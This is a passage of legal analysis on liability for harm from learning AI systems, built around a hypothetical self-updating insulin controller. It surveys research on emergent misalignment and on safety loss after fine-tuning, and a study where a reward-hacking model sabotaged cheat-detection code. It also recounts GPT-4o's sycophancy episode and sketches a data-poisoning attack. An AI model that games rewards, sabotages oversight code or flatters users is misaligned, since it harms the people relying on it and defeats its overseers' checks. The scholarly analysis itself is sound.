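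Herbosch thinks the foreseeability test requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. Scholars who think AI defeats this test are, in Herbosch's view, guilty of technological exceptionalism, the habit of assuming that old law must fail when applied to a new technology. AI systems are known to make errors, and the resulting damage is usually easy to name, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

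Herbosch's reply works because the systems he discusses are "weak" AI, built for specific tasks whose failures are easy to list. He admits this limit and accepts that a future "strong" AI might behave in ways that nobody could categorise. The limit matters more in late 2026 than when he wrote, because one model may now write code, give medical advice and run a firm's purchasing. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls these models "polymathic" and "protean". The dosing controller, by contrast, can only give too much insulin or too little, so its maker can foresee every category of dosing error.

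According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), AI failures can be divided into malfunction, misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Proximate cause handles malfunction easily, the post argues, but misalignment is a challenge. The controller was arguably misaligned, because it faithfully pursued its reward at the patient's expense. But the result was an ordinary overdose, and it is hard to see why a company should escape liability because its device had the wrong goal rather than a broken sensor. Misalignment becomes a real difficulty for proximate cause when a system has many ways to act on a wrong goal.

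### Small updates with wide effects

Experiments on general-purpose models support the sceptics. Much of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took chat models trained to refuse dangerous requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless instructions, without trying to make them less safe. They then gave each model 330 forbidden requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 5.5% of the requests before fine-tuning and 31.8% afterwards. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, the figure rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

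*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security holes to a user's program without mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original model never did. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the fairer figure.

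In control experiments, the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions from the examples, as well as the habit of writing insecure code.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports. It occurred at rates of up to 40%, and even in a model with only half a billion weights. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), by an Anthropic team, describes a case closer to Cursor's. The team gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reward on real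 training tasks that allowed the cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating in 12% of attempts.

In early 2025, a maker apparently could not have been expected to foresee that a narrow update would change a language model's behaviour elsewhere. Before publication, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. A company that caused such an effect in 2024 would have had good evidence that its profession did not expect it. Now anyone who fine-tunes a language model can read that a narrow update may have this effect, and that a harmless-looking one may weaken the model's safety training.

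Emergent misalignment is a known hazard of updating a model, although nobody can say which update will trigger it. Water companies similarly cannot predict which pipe will burst in a frost, but they know that some will. A maker does not need to predict the bad update if it repeats all its safety tests after every update, including tests on subjects that the new training did not cover. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found an internal signal that tracked the effect and showed that training on a few hundred benign examples could undo it.

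A court could not use these experiments to estimate how often ordinary updates go wrong in this way. Most of them used training data chosen to provoke the effect, and they measured answers to test questions, not injuries. They also tested language models, so their results don't carry over to the dosing controller, which has no views about humanity that could affect its doses. The results matter most for a general-purpose assistant that updates every week. If its maker trained it on coding and it then talked a user into self-harm, the maker would have had a reasonable argument in 2024 that the harm was unforeseeable, but that argument would be weak today.

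### Who made the system hard to predict

Abungu argues that AI developers create their systems' unpredictability through design choices. Engineers practice abstraction, which means defining a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, considers the water and beans that go in and the coffee that comes out, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, in his account, AI developers define the problem as accuracy and choose the architecture that scores best, without considering whether anyone can explain or predict the result. Opacity follows from that omission. Developers also choose autonomy when they write a reward and let the model find its own way to increase it. Abungu thinks it would be unfair for them to defend themselves by citing unpredictability that they engineered.

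AI companies spend a good deal on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but he sees this as an attempt to repair the effects of their earlier choice to use opaque methods. He also rejects the defense that every developer uses these methods, because courts have long held that a whole industry's custom can be careless.

Abungu proposes that judges decide duty using a broad category of foreseeable harm, while juries keep the detailed questions of breach and proximate cause. He would also have courts keep existing law where it already helps injured people, as in Oregon, which practically presumes foreseeability at the duty stage. In his example of the duty rule, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In New York, where judges decide duty on very specific facts, the developer could argue today that nobody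 could have predicted this particular scheduling error and win before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the case would reach a jury, which could still find that the developer took reasonable care.

Abungu's argument is weak where it assumes that developers have a choice. Abungu lists decision trees and rule-based systems as more transparent options, but no decision tree can do what a large language model does. The alternative to a large language model is often not to build the product. Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his paper, that American law does not count staying out of the business as a reasonable precaution. So Abungu's argument may justify moving the burden of unpredictability onto developers, but it does not show that they were careless. It fits the dosing controller much better, because insulin makers had workable alternatives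 in a fixed dosing formula or a frozen model. The company gave up predictability when it let the weights change every week without anyone approving the changes.

Makers have little incentive to look for harmful behaviour in their models. Rane would correct this with a set of presumptions against AI creators, which they could rebut with evidence. They could, for instance, publish full analyses of how the model behaves or have independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses. This would reward makers for looking. It would work less well for a model that updates its weights every week, because a test of the January version is weak evidence of how the model behaves after update 36, and an independent test every week would be expensive.

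Ramakrishnan sees the same problem and doubts that courts can fix it. The threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since whatever they write down may later prove that they knew. He wants government or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate. He also proposes that when a model plainly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, a plaintiff should reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. A dosing device that puts a sleeping patient into a seizure would be a strong candidate for this rule.

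### Hindsight and liability without limit

An accident's causes look obvious once it has happened. After reading about 36 updates and a reward with no penalty for lows, almost anyone would say the company should have known. American courts tell juries to ask what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but people find it hard to ignore an outcome they already know.

An injury is still some evidence about the maker's conduct. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil discusses how juries might estimate the risk that a developer took. He says that the way a system failed can reveal what its developers knew or should have known, but he warns against reading too much into it. For example, suppose that one device maker in ten skips proper testing, and that its devices are ten times as likely to cause an overdose. After an overdose,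 the chance that the device's maker skipped testing rises from 10% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. If only one maker in fifty skips testing, the chance is about 17%. A jury will rarely know how common skipped testing is, so the injured person needs evidence about what this maker did.

Another worry is that broad categories remove the limit altogether. Everyone knows that something may go wrong with a learning system, and if that were enough, every harm would be foreseeable. Karnow saw this problem in 1996, and it is a good reason to reject descriptions like "harm from AI". Abungu's category is nearly that broad, but he limits it to personal injury and uses it only to settle the question of duty. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom he quotes as critics, object that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate.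 Abungu replies that victims still need compensation, and that developers may take general precautions, such as using more transparent models.

In practice, the need to prove breach limits negligence liability even when foreseeability is easy to prove. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose that one update in 200 contains a fault that would cause a $5 million injury. The expected loss per update is then $25,000, so a company would be careless to skip a $10,000 weekly replay on simulated evening exercisers, but not to skip a $2 million clinical trial of every update.

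### What courts have done so far

Courts have decided little of this so far, and the best-known American cases are about systems that did not update themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in 2024 at the age of 14. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had encouraged him shortly before his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. On duty, she held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app to the public and could control that risk. At this stage, Florida courts consider only whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of risk, so Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have predicted the chatbot's words. This is close to the rule Abungu wants elsewhere.

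The ruling did not lead to a trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the court had dismissed the case after a settlement, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases. No jury in Garcia's case considered whether reasonable developers would have foreseen the death, and the ruling binds no other court.

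*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a jury. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, who should have been watching the road. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla a third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal.

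The claims were for defective design and failure to warn, so the case was not a pure test of negligence. But foresight was central, because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to trust Autopilot too much and look away. Rane reads the verdict as part of a wider pattern in which people reject attempts to pass the blame to the user. One verdict is weak evidence of a pattern, but it does show that ordinary people can decide what a maker should have expected without understanding how the software reached its decision.

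### A real update that went wrong

The closest real event to update 36 is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI described it in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The company wanted the model to take better account of what users liked, so its changes included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change looked helpful when staff tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people.

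OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It went ahead and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

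A court would have little trouble finding this harm foreseeable. Researchers had described sycophancy in language models years earlier, OpenAI was already trying to prevent it, and a reward based on approval is an obvious way to increase it. OpenAI did not anticipate how several changes would combine. To prove breach, a plaintiff would show that OpenAI knew about this kind of harm, had no test for it, and had received a warning from its own testers.

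In two later lawsuits, families blame GPT-4o's general tendency to please users and keep them talking, rather than the few days when the update was live. Ramakrishnan lists the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed that November, among the first tort cases over models of this kind. Adam Raine, 16, died two weeks before the update, and Zane Shamblin, 23, died three months after OpenAI withdrew it. In its answer to the Raine family, OpenAI attributed Adam's death partly to misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, so a court may have to decide what the maker of a chatbot should expect of a troubled teenager.

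The April update also differed from the dosing controller's updates in a way that matters for liability. OpenAI's staff chose the reward, read the test results, heard the doubts and decided to release, so a plaintiff could point to a particular decision. No one decided to release update 36, so the patient's lawyers would have to go back to the decision to let updates go out without approval, and argue that it was careless to run such a process unmonitored. That should not be difficult, since OpenAI missed the problem even with people watching. But OpenAI's users saw the flattery and complained within hours, while the controller's patients were asleep and could not notice a problem.

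## Can a system's own learned behaviour count as force majeure?

Suppose a hospital leases 500 dosing controllers from the company under a contract that requires every dose to stay within stated limits. After update 36, the hospital takes the devices out of use, rents ordinary pumps, pays nurses for extra night checks and sends the company the bill. The company refuses to pay, arguing that nobody there chose the new doses. Lawyers would call this a plea of force majeure, an event that excuses a party from performing because it was outside that party's control and could not reasonably be foreseen or avoided. The exact test varies by contract and legal system.

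In England or the United States, the company could not use the hospital's contract against an injured patient who never signed it. In France, however, force majeure is also a defence to claims outside contract, and French judges have carefully considered harm that comes from inside a machine.

### Force majeure and its neighbours

In common-law countries, a party can usually plead force majeure only if the contract provides for it, and the clause's wording determines how far the excuse goes. In a 2015 decision quoted by the law firm Rosenberg & Estis (2022), New York's highest court described force majeure as an event beyond the parties' control that prevents performance and "may excuse nonperformance".

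Without a force majeure clause, a party has to rely on narrower doctrines. Impossibility applies when an event destroys the subject of the contract or the means of performing it. Frustration of purpose applies when performance is still possible but has become pointless, as when a man rented a London flat to watch the 1902 coronation procession and the King fell ill. (English lawyers use "frustration" for both.) According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose*, these defenses rarely succeed in New York. Impracticability, a rule in the American code on sales of goods, excuses a seller when delivery becomes unreasonably difficult because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. An act of God is a natural event, such as an extraordinary flood, that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. A software update cannot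 be an act of God, because people made the software.

Article 1218 of the French Civil Code defines force majeure, and it applies even if the contract does not mention it. The event must be beyond the control of the party that owes performance, must not have been reasonably foreseeable by that party when the contract was made, and must have effects that appropriate measures could not avoid. Only that party can plead force majeure. The Cour de cassation (2020), France's highest civil court, considered the case of a couple who had booked a stay. The husband fell ill during the stay, and his wife left to accompany him to a place more than 130 kilometres away. The court held that customers who could not use the service could not end the contract by pleading force majeure.

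### Was the event beyond the company's control?

In 1980 the Kel Kim Corporation leased an empty supermarket in Clifton Park, New York, and turned it into a roller-skating rink. The lease required at least $1 million of liability insurance for any one accident. Six years later the insurer declined to renew the policy because of doubts about its reinsurer's finances. Insurance was scarce at the time, and no one would sell Kel Kim more than $500,000 of cover. The lease excused delays caused by labour disputes, riots, war, bad weather and a few other events, "or other similar causes beyond the control of such party".

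In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals ruled for the landlord. It held that a force majeure clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that prevented performance, and that general words at the end of a list cover only events of the same kind as those listed. The listed events all interrupted daily business on the premises, whereas the insurance protected the landlord. Kel Kim, the tenant, could also have foreseen the difficulty and guarded against it in the lease.

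On this reading, a supplier that wants an excuse for what its system learns has to write one into the contract, because a list of fires, strikes and wars doesn't cover anything like a bad update. A broader clause may do better. *Broad Force Majeure Clause Enforced* (Commercial Division Blog, 2017) reports that a New York appeal court enforced one that year because the parties' own definition governs. Under *Kel Kim*, a company that promises the hospital to stay insured also takes the risk that insurers will stop selling the cover.

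French courts face the question of control more directly, because French law makes people liable for things in their charge. Wagner (2012), in *Custodian's Liability*, traces the modern rule to the *Jand'heur* judgment of 1930, in a case where a truck had seriously injured a pedestrian. Until then, a custodian (the person with the use, direction and control of a thing) could escape liability by rebutting a presumption of fault. Since then, proving due care has not been enough, and the custodian has to show an external cause that was both unforeseeable and unavoidable.

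A bottle of cider is a closer comparison to software than a truck is. In *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a bottle exploded in a shop and injured an employee. The appeal court dismissed her claim because only her own testimony showed that the bottle had exploded spontaneously. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision because the bottle was dangerous in itself, so she did not have to prove that nothing outside it had caused the explosion.

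For things with an "internal dynamism" of this kind, French courts have sometimes distinguished custody of a thing's handling from custody of its structure, which may stay with the manufacturer. The patient wears the dosing controller, but the company rewrites its weights every week, so the company could hardly deny having custody of its structure. The distinction may matter less now, since some French writers consider it obsolete after France's 1998 law on defective products.

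The company's best argument under French law is that its controller's learned behaviour resembles an illness, which nobody chose and which developed out of sight. The University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation — Contract Law — Termination* summarises a 1998 case in which the Cour de cassation released a student from a contract for courses that she was too ill to attend, although illness is not an external event. So in contract cases, an event can arise inside a party and still be beyond its control. But unlike the student, who did not choose her illness, the company decided every week to let the weights change, and it could have stopped.

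### Could the company have foreseen it?

Two French decisions of 14 April 2006 set out what a party must have been unable to foresee, and when. In the first, Mr Mittenaere had ordered a specially designed machine from Mr Pacholczyk, the only person who could build it. Pacholczyk had a wrist infection and postponed delivery, then developed cancer and died some months later. Mittenaere objected that Pacholczyk had already been off work for months when he promised the new delivery date. The Cour de cassation (2006) nevertheless accepted force majeure, because the illness was unforeseeable when the parties made the contract and irresistible afterwards.

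In a negligence case over update 36, a court can examine what the company knew in September, after 35 earlier updates. In a French contract case, it would ask what the company could have foreseen when the hospital signed, perhaps in January, before any update had gone out. The earlier date helps the company only a little. It knew in January that it was selling a dosing system whose weights would change every week, and anyone selling such a system can foresee that an update may make the doses worse.

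The second decision, published with commentary in *Les critères de la force majeure dans la responsabilité délictuelle* (2006), concerned a woman who died on the tracks of the Paris transport network. The courts found that she had thrown herself in front of the train. Her act fully excused the network because it was unforeseeable and irresistible at the time of the accident, and the network had broken no safety rule.

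If a company made the same argument about a patient's late run, it could at most reduce what it owes, because nobody could call an evening run unforeseeable. Even that reduction now looks doubtful in France. In May 2026 the Cour de cassation (2026) ruled on the case of a 15-year-old who became tetraplegic after diving into shallow water at a holiday camp in 2006. The appeal court had limited his compensation to 40% because he had been imprudent. The Cour set that limit aside, holding that a professional organiser that gives no safety instructions cannot blame the victim's imprudence. The ruling concerns sport and leisure, and a court would have to extend it to medical devices, but a company that never warned its patients about exercise would be in much the same position as the organiser.

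### Could the company have avoided it?

On the night of 8 August 2011, during the London riots, a group of youths broke into a Sony warehouse in Enfield and set it on fire, destroying stock that the video company 2 Entertain kept there. Sony's contract with 2 Entertain excused failures caused by "circumstances beyond the reasonable control of the party affected" and listed fire, riot and malicious damage as examples, but Sony still lost the case.

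Mrs Justice O'Farrell (2020), in *2 Entertain Video Limited and others v Sony DADC*, accepted that the riots were unforeseen and unprecedented. But intruders had entered the building before, including at the same corner, which a security report had identified as a weak point. National guidance warned of arson, but Sony had never assessed the risk. The youths got in within a minute, using a garden hoe and sticks. A complete fence and stronger doors would probably have kept them out, and sprinklers would probably have contained the fire. One expert cited statistics in which only three of 2,800 warehouse fires had damaged more than 1,000 square metres where there were sprinklers.

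The judge therefore asked whether Sony could have prevented the loss, not only whether it could have prevented a riot. The company would have difficulty with the same test, because a cap on bedtime doses would have prevented the overdose. Sony also could not plead ignorance of the national guidance, since a business that stores goods for others should know it. A company that updates medical software every week would also find it hard to claim that it did not know about published faults in reward-based training.

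### Airlines and their technical faults

European air-passenger law is the closest comparison for a learning system, because courts applying it have often had to decide which failures are a normal part of running a complicated machine. An airline owes passengers fixed compensation for cancellations and long delays unless it proves that they were caused by "extraordinary circumstances" it could not have avoided by taking all reasonable measures.

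In *Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia* (2008), the airline had cancelled a flight from Vienna because of a complex engine defect. The EU's Court of Justice held that a technical problem is extraordinary only if it stems from an event that is not inherent in the airline's normal activity and is beyond its actual control. *Van der Lans v KLM* (2015) applied this rule to a flight from Quito that reached Amsterdam 29 hours late because two parts had failed. The fault was hard to anticipate, since neither part had exceeded its average lifetime and the manufacturer had given no warning. KLM still had to pay, because keeping aircraft in working order is part of running an airline.

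The court has also applied the rule strictly to airline crews. According to a 2025 text from the Council of the European Union, the court ruled that even the sudden death of an essential crew member shortly before departure is not extraordinary. Pacholczyk's illness excused him, but he worked alone, whereas an airline can organise replacements.

Courts treat external events differently. In October 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) accepted that a lightning strike that forces safety inspections is an extraordinary circumstance, although *When Lightning Strikes* (2025) points out that the court reads the exception strictly. A shortage of baggage loaders employed by the airport may also qualify, according to Agence Europe. The law firm DAC Beachcroft nevertheless thinks recent judgments have gone firmly against airlines that try to widen the defence.

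By this reasoning, the bad behaviour of update 36 is inherent in the company's business. The product works by changing its weights, and update 36, like every other update, moved them towards a higher reward. The company's position is weaker than KLM's, because the company wrote its own reward, whereas KLM had bought its parts from someone else.

A distributor that only resells the controller has a better argument. In *Wallentin-Hermann* the court said that a hidden manufacturing defect could be extraordinary if the manufacturer or a regulator revealed that it affected aircraft already in service. In June 2024 it also accepted hidden design defects as extraordinary, in cases involving Finnair and the Polish airline LOT. Update 36 was likewise a hidden fault from the manufacturer that affected the whole fleet. The distributor would still have to show that it took reasonable measures, such as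 keeping ordinary pumps in reserve or insisting on the right to delay an update.

Another argument supports treating suppliers more leniently. The Council's 2025 text proposes counting some technical problems as extraordinary, so that passengers' rights do not compromise safety. An airline that has to pay for every grounded aircraft has a reason to fly one that may be unsafe. Likewise, a supplier that has to pay whenever it withdraws its devices has a reason to leave a doubtful update running. This argument supports excusing a prompt withdrawal, but it gives little reason to excuse a company whose bad update has already hurt someone.

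### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike released a flawed update to its Falcon software that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Like update 36, the update went out automatically to a very large number of machines at once, although people had written it and Falcon had not learned the fault from its users.

Five days later, the law firm Browne Jacobson advised suppliers to check whether a force majeure clause might protect them. The firm's *CrowdStrike* (2024) also noted that no outside attacker appeared to be involved, which makes it harder to argue that the event had an external cause.

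The main court dispute has been over carelessness. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let it try to prove gross negligence. According to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), Delta says that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. Delta also complains that CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. If Delta proves either point, a force majeure plea would also fail, because CrowdStrike could easily have avoided the crash.

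Other rulings on the outage addressed different questions. A federal judge let passengers pursue refund claims against Delta (Insurance Journal, *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Computer Outage*, 2025). According to CrowdStrike (2025), a court in Texas dismissed passengers' claims against the software maker because federal airline law displaces them. A shareholder suit failed in January 2026 because the shareholders had not adequately alleged an intent to defraud (Insurance Journal, 2026).

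None of these rulings decided a force majeure plea. The US Department of Transportation came closest to giving an official answer when it classed the cancellations as "controllable" by the airlines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That classification determines how airlines must look after stranded passengers and does not bind a court in a contract case. The department ended its inquiry into Delta in June 2026. Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* reports that Delta thanked the department for recognising "catastrophic circumstances", but that phrase was Delta's own.

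### Whose knowledge counts when a program acts

None of these disputes involved a system that learns. A Singapore case about trading programs comes closer, because nobody chose the disputed trades individually. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 a lapse in its own systems left few orders on its books. A program belonging to a trader, B2C2, then sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set a fallback price in case market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were based on a mistake B2C2 must have known about.

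In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew about any mistake by the other party, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price in order to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood. The court attributed the program's conduct to its owner and did not treat it as an outside event, which weakens a company's plea that its system's learned behaviour was force majeure.

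The programs in that case were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge left open how the law should treat a computer that might be said to have a mind of its own. If a court extended the decision to the dosing controller, it would have to choose the date at which the engineers' knowledge counts. September would make more sense than January, for the same reasons as in negligence.

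### If an outsider poisoned the data

The company's plea is much more plausible if a criminal caused the bad update. The 10,000 devices report 70,000 patient-nights a week. If 2% of them involve both evening exercise and high bedtime glucose, that is 1,400 nights. Suppose an attacker connects 200 fake devices that each report such a night every night, with a large bedtime dose and perfect glucose by morning. They add another 1,400 nights a week, so the fleet looks only 2% bigger, but half of the data on such nights is now false, and the next update raises doses for evening exercisers.

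This attack did come from outside, and the company did not want it, but a court that followed the Sony judgment would still ask whether the company could have prevented the loss. Poisoning is a known hazard of systems that learn from use. The company could have accepted readings only from registered devices, limited how far a single week's data could raise any dose, and tested the new weights on simulated evening exercisers. If it did none of this, the attack would not excuse the company.

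The company would also have to prove that the attack happened. According to a 2004 note on how the law developed after the cider case, French courts presume a defect in the thing itself when nobody can establish the exact origin of the harm. A company that kept no record of which devices sent which readings could therefore lose even if it was the victim of a crime.

The plea could succeed if the company had taken all these precautions and the attacker had got round them, perhaps by stealing the keys that authorise updates and writing new weights straight onto the devices. It would help if the contract listed cyberattacks. The excuse would still be temporary. The lease in *Kel Kim* excused a party only "for the period of the delay", and a company that had kept its January weights could restore them within days, after which it would have no excuse for a dose outside the limits.

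### How contracts share the risk

Software suppliers rely more on liability caps than on force majeure clauses. Delta puts its losses at about $500 million, but a lawyer for CrowdStrike expects the contract to limit the remaining claims to single-digit millions, less than 2% of that amount, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Georgia courts generally refuse to let such terms protect a party from its own gross negligence, which is probably one reason Delta alleges gross negligence.

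AI companies also cap their liability. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited it, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the hospital paid the company $1 million a year on similar terms and spent $3 million replacing the controllers, it would recover at most a third of its costs, and the company would not need to plead force majeure. The model clauses for public bodies buying AI, which an EU expert community updated in March 2025, would give a public hospital documentation and human oversight, but they leave liability to the main contract.

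A liability cap protects a supplier only against the losses its wording covers. Sony's contract limited its liability for lost goods to the cost of manufacturing replacements, but O'Farrell held that the cap did not apply to 2 Entertain's lost profits after the fire had also destroyed the distribution service.

In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A company can therefore cap what it owes the hospital for rented pumps, but not what it owes a patient whose brain was damaged by its negligence.

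## Strict liability and the development-risk defence

A patient can lose a negligence claim if the company took good precautions, even if her overdose was entirely foreseeable. Product liability law gives her another way to sue, under strict liability, where the company's care hardly matters. Most industrial countries apply some form of strict liability to the makers of defective products, but most of these countries also excuse a maker who shows that nobody could have discovered the defect. Because of this excuse, called the development-risk defence, foreseeability still matters for a device that changes its own weights, although the maker now carries the burden of proof.

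### What the patient no longer has to prove

European product liability law goes back to a 1985 directive, a type of EU law that each member state has to write into its own statutes. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so the court examines the product rather than how careful its engineers were.

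In the earlier example, one update in 200 has a fault that would cause a $5 million injury. Suppose that only the $2 million clinical trial would reveal it. Skipping the trial is not negligent, because the expected loss is only $25,000 per update, so under negligence law the patient bears the loss herself. Under strict liability the company pays the $5 million, but it will probably still skip the trial, because paying for one injury in every 200 updates is far cheaper than running 200 trials.

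The patient still has to prove a defect, and a single low is not enough to prove either a defect or carelessness. Her best evidence is that the January weights would have set a smaller dose from the same readings. Under the 1985 directive, that evidence also helps the company, because Article 7(b) excused a producer if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The obvious case is a sound toaster that a repairer later damages. But the wording also covers a controller that doses safely in January and dangerously in September, even though the company itself sent out the change. The patient could reply that the defect was the flawed reward, which the system had from the start. She might well win that argument, but the law should not require her to make it.

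### When is a defect undiscoverable?

Under the development-risk defence in Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive, a producer avoids liability by proving that "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time of supply was "not such as to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

Britain's version of the defence, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, asked what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission thought this turned strict liability back into negligence, since a producer could plead its industry's usual precautions, and it took Britain to court. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could cite no British judgment that had read the Act so generously. The court explained that the directive's test is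 the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, provided that knowledge was accessible at the time. Industry practice and what the particular producer knew are irrelevant. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had illustrated the accessibility limit with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal. The judges left the difficult cases to national courts.

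Much of what is known about AI failures may not be accessible, because most companies do not describe their bad updates as frankly as Cursor did. If a rival had learned about broken tool calls and kept quiet, its discovery would not count against Cursor. The defence therefore protects companies more when their industry publishes less, which is an unfortunate incentive, though a company can hardly call its own records inaccessible.

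A known danger that nobody can detect is a harder problem. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products supplied from March 1988 onwards. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infectious, but for much of the period they could not tell which, because scientists had not yet identified the virus or had no test for it. The blood authorities argued that the public could not expect the impossible and that, even if the blood was defective, the defence covered them because nobody could have found the infection in a particular bag.

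Mr Justice Burton rejected both arguments. Patients were entitled to expect clean blood because nobody had told them about the risk, and whether the authorities could have avoided it was irrelevant. He held that "the existence of the defect" in the defence refers to the type of defect. Once accessible knowledge shows that the type exists, a producer who goes on supplying the product does so at its own risk. This applied even though the authorities had a duty to supply hospitals and could not just stop.

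English judges have since questioned part of this. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a claim over an artificial hip that broke, Mr Justice Hickinbottom thought that avoidability could sometimes bear on whether a product is defective. His criticism does not extend to Burton's reading of the defence, which works against sellers of products known to fail occasionally in ways that tests miss.

### The new directive and systems that learn

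*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Only injured people can claim, so the hospital that leased 500 controllers could not use the directive to recover the cost of replacement pumps.

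A court deciding whether a product is defective must now consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain it and guide judges in reading it, state more bluntly that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to directly rejecting Matthias's responsibility gap. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but a company that pleads unpredictability in an EU court will have this one cited against it. A warning that the product learns and may change would not help much either, since listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe.

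Under two more recitals, people may expect especially high safety from life-sustaining devices, and a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All 10,000 controllers run the same weights in any given week, so if one patient proved that update 36 was defective, everyone else injured by that update could rely on the same proof.

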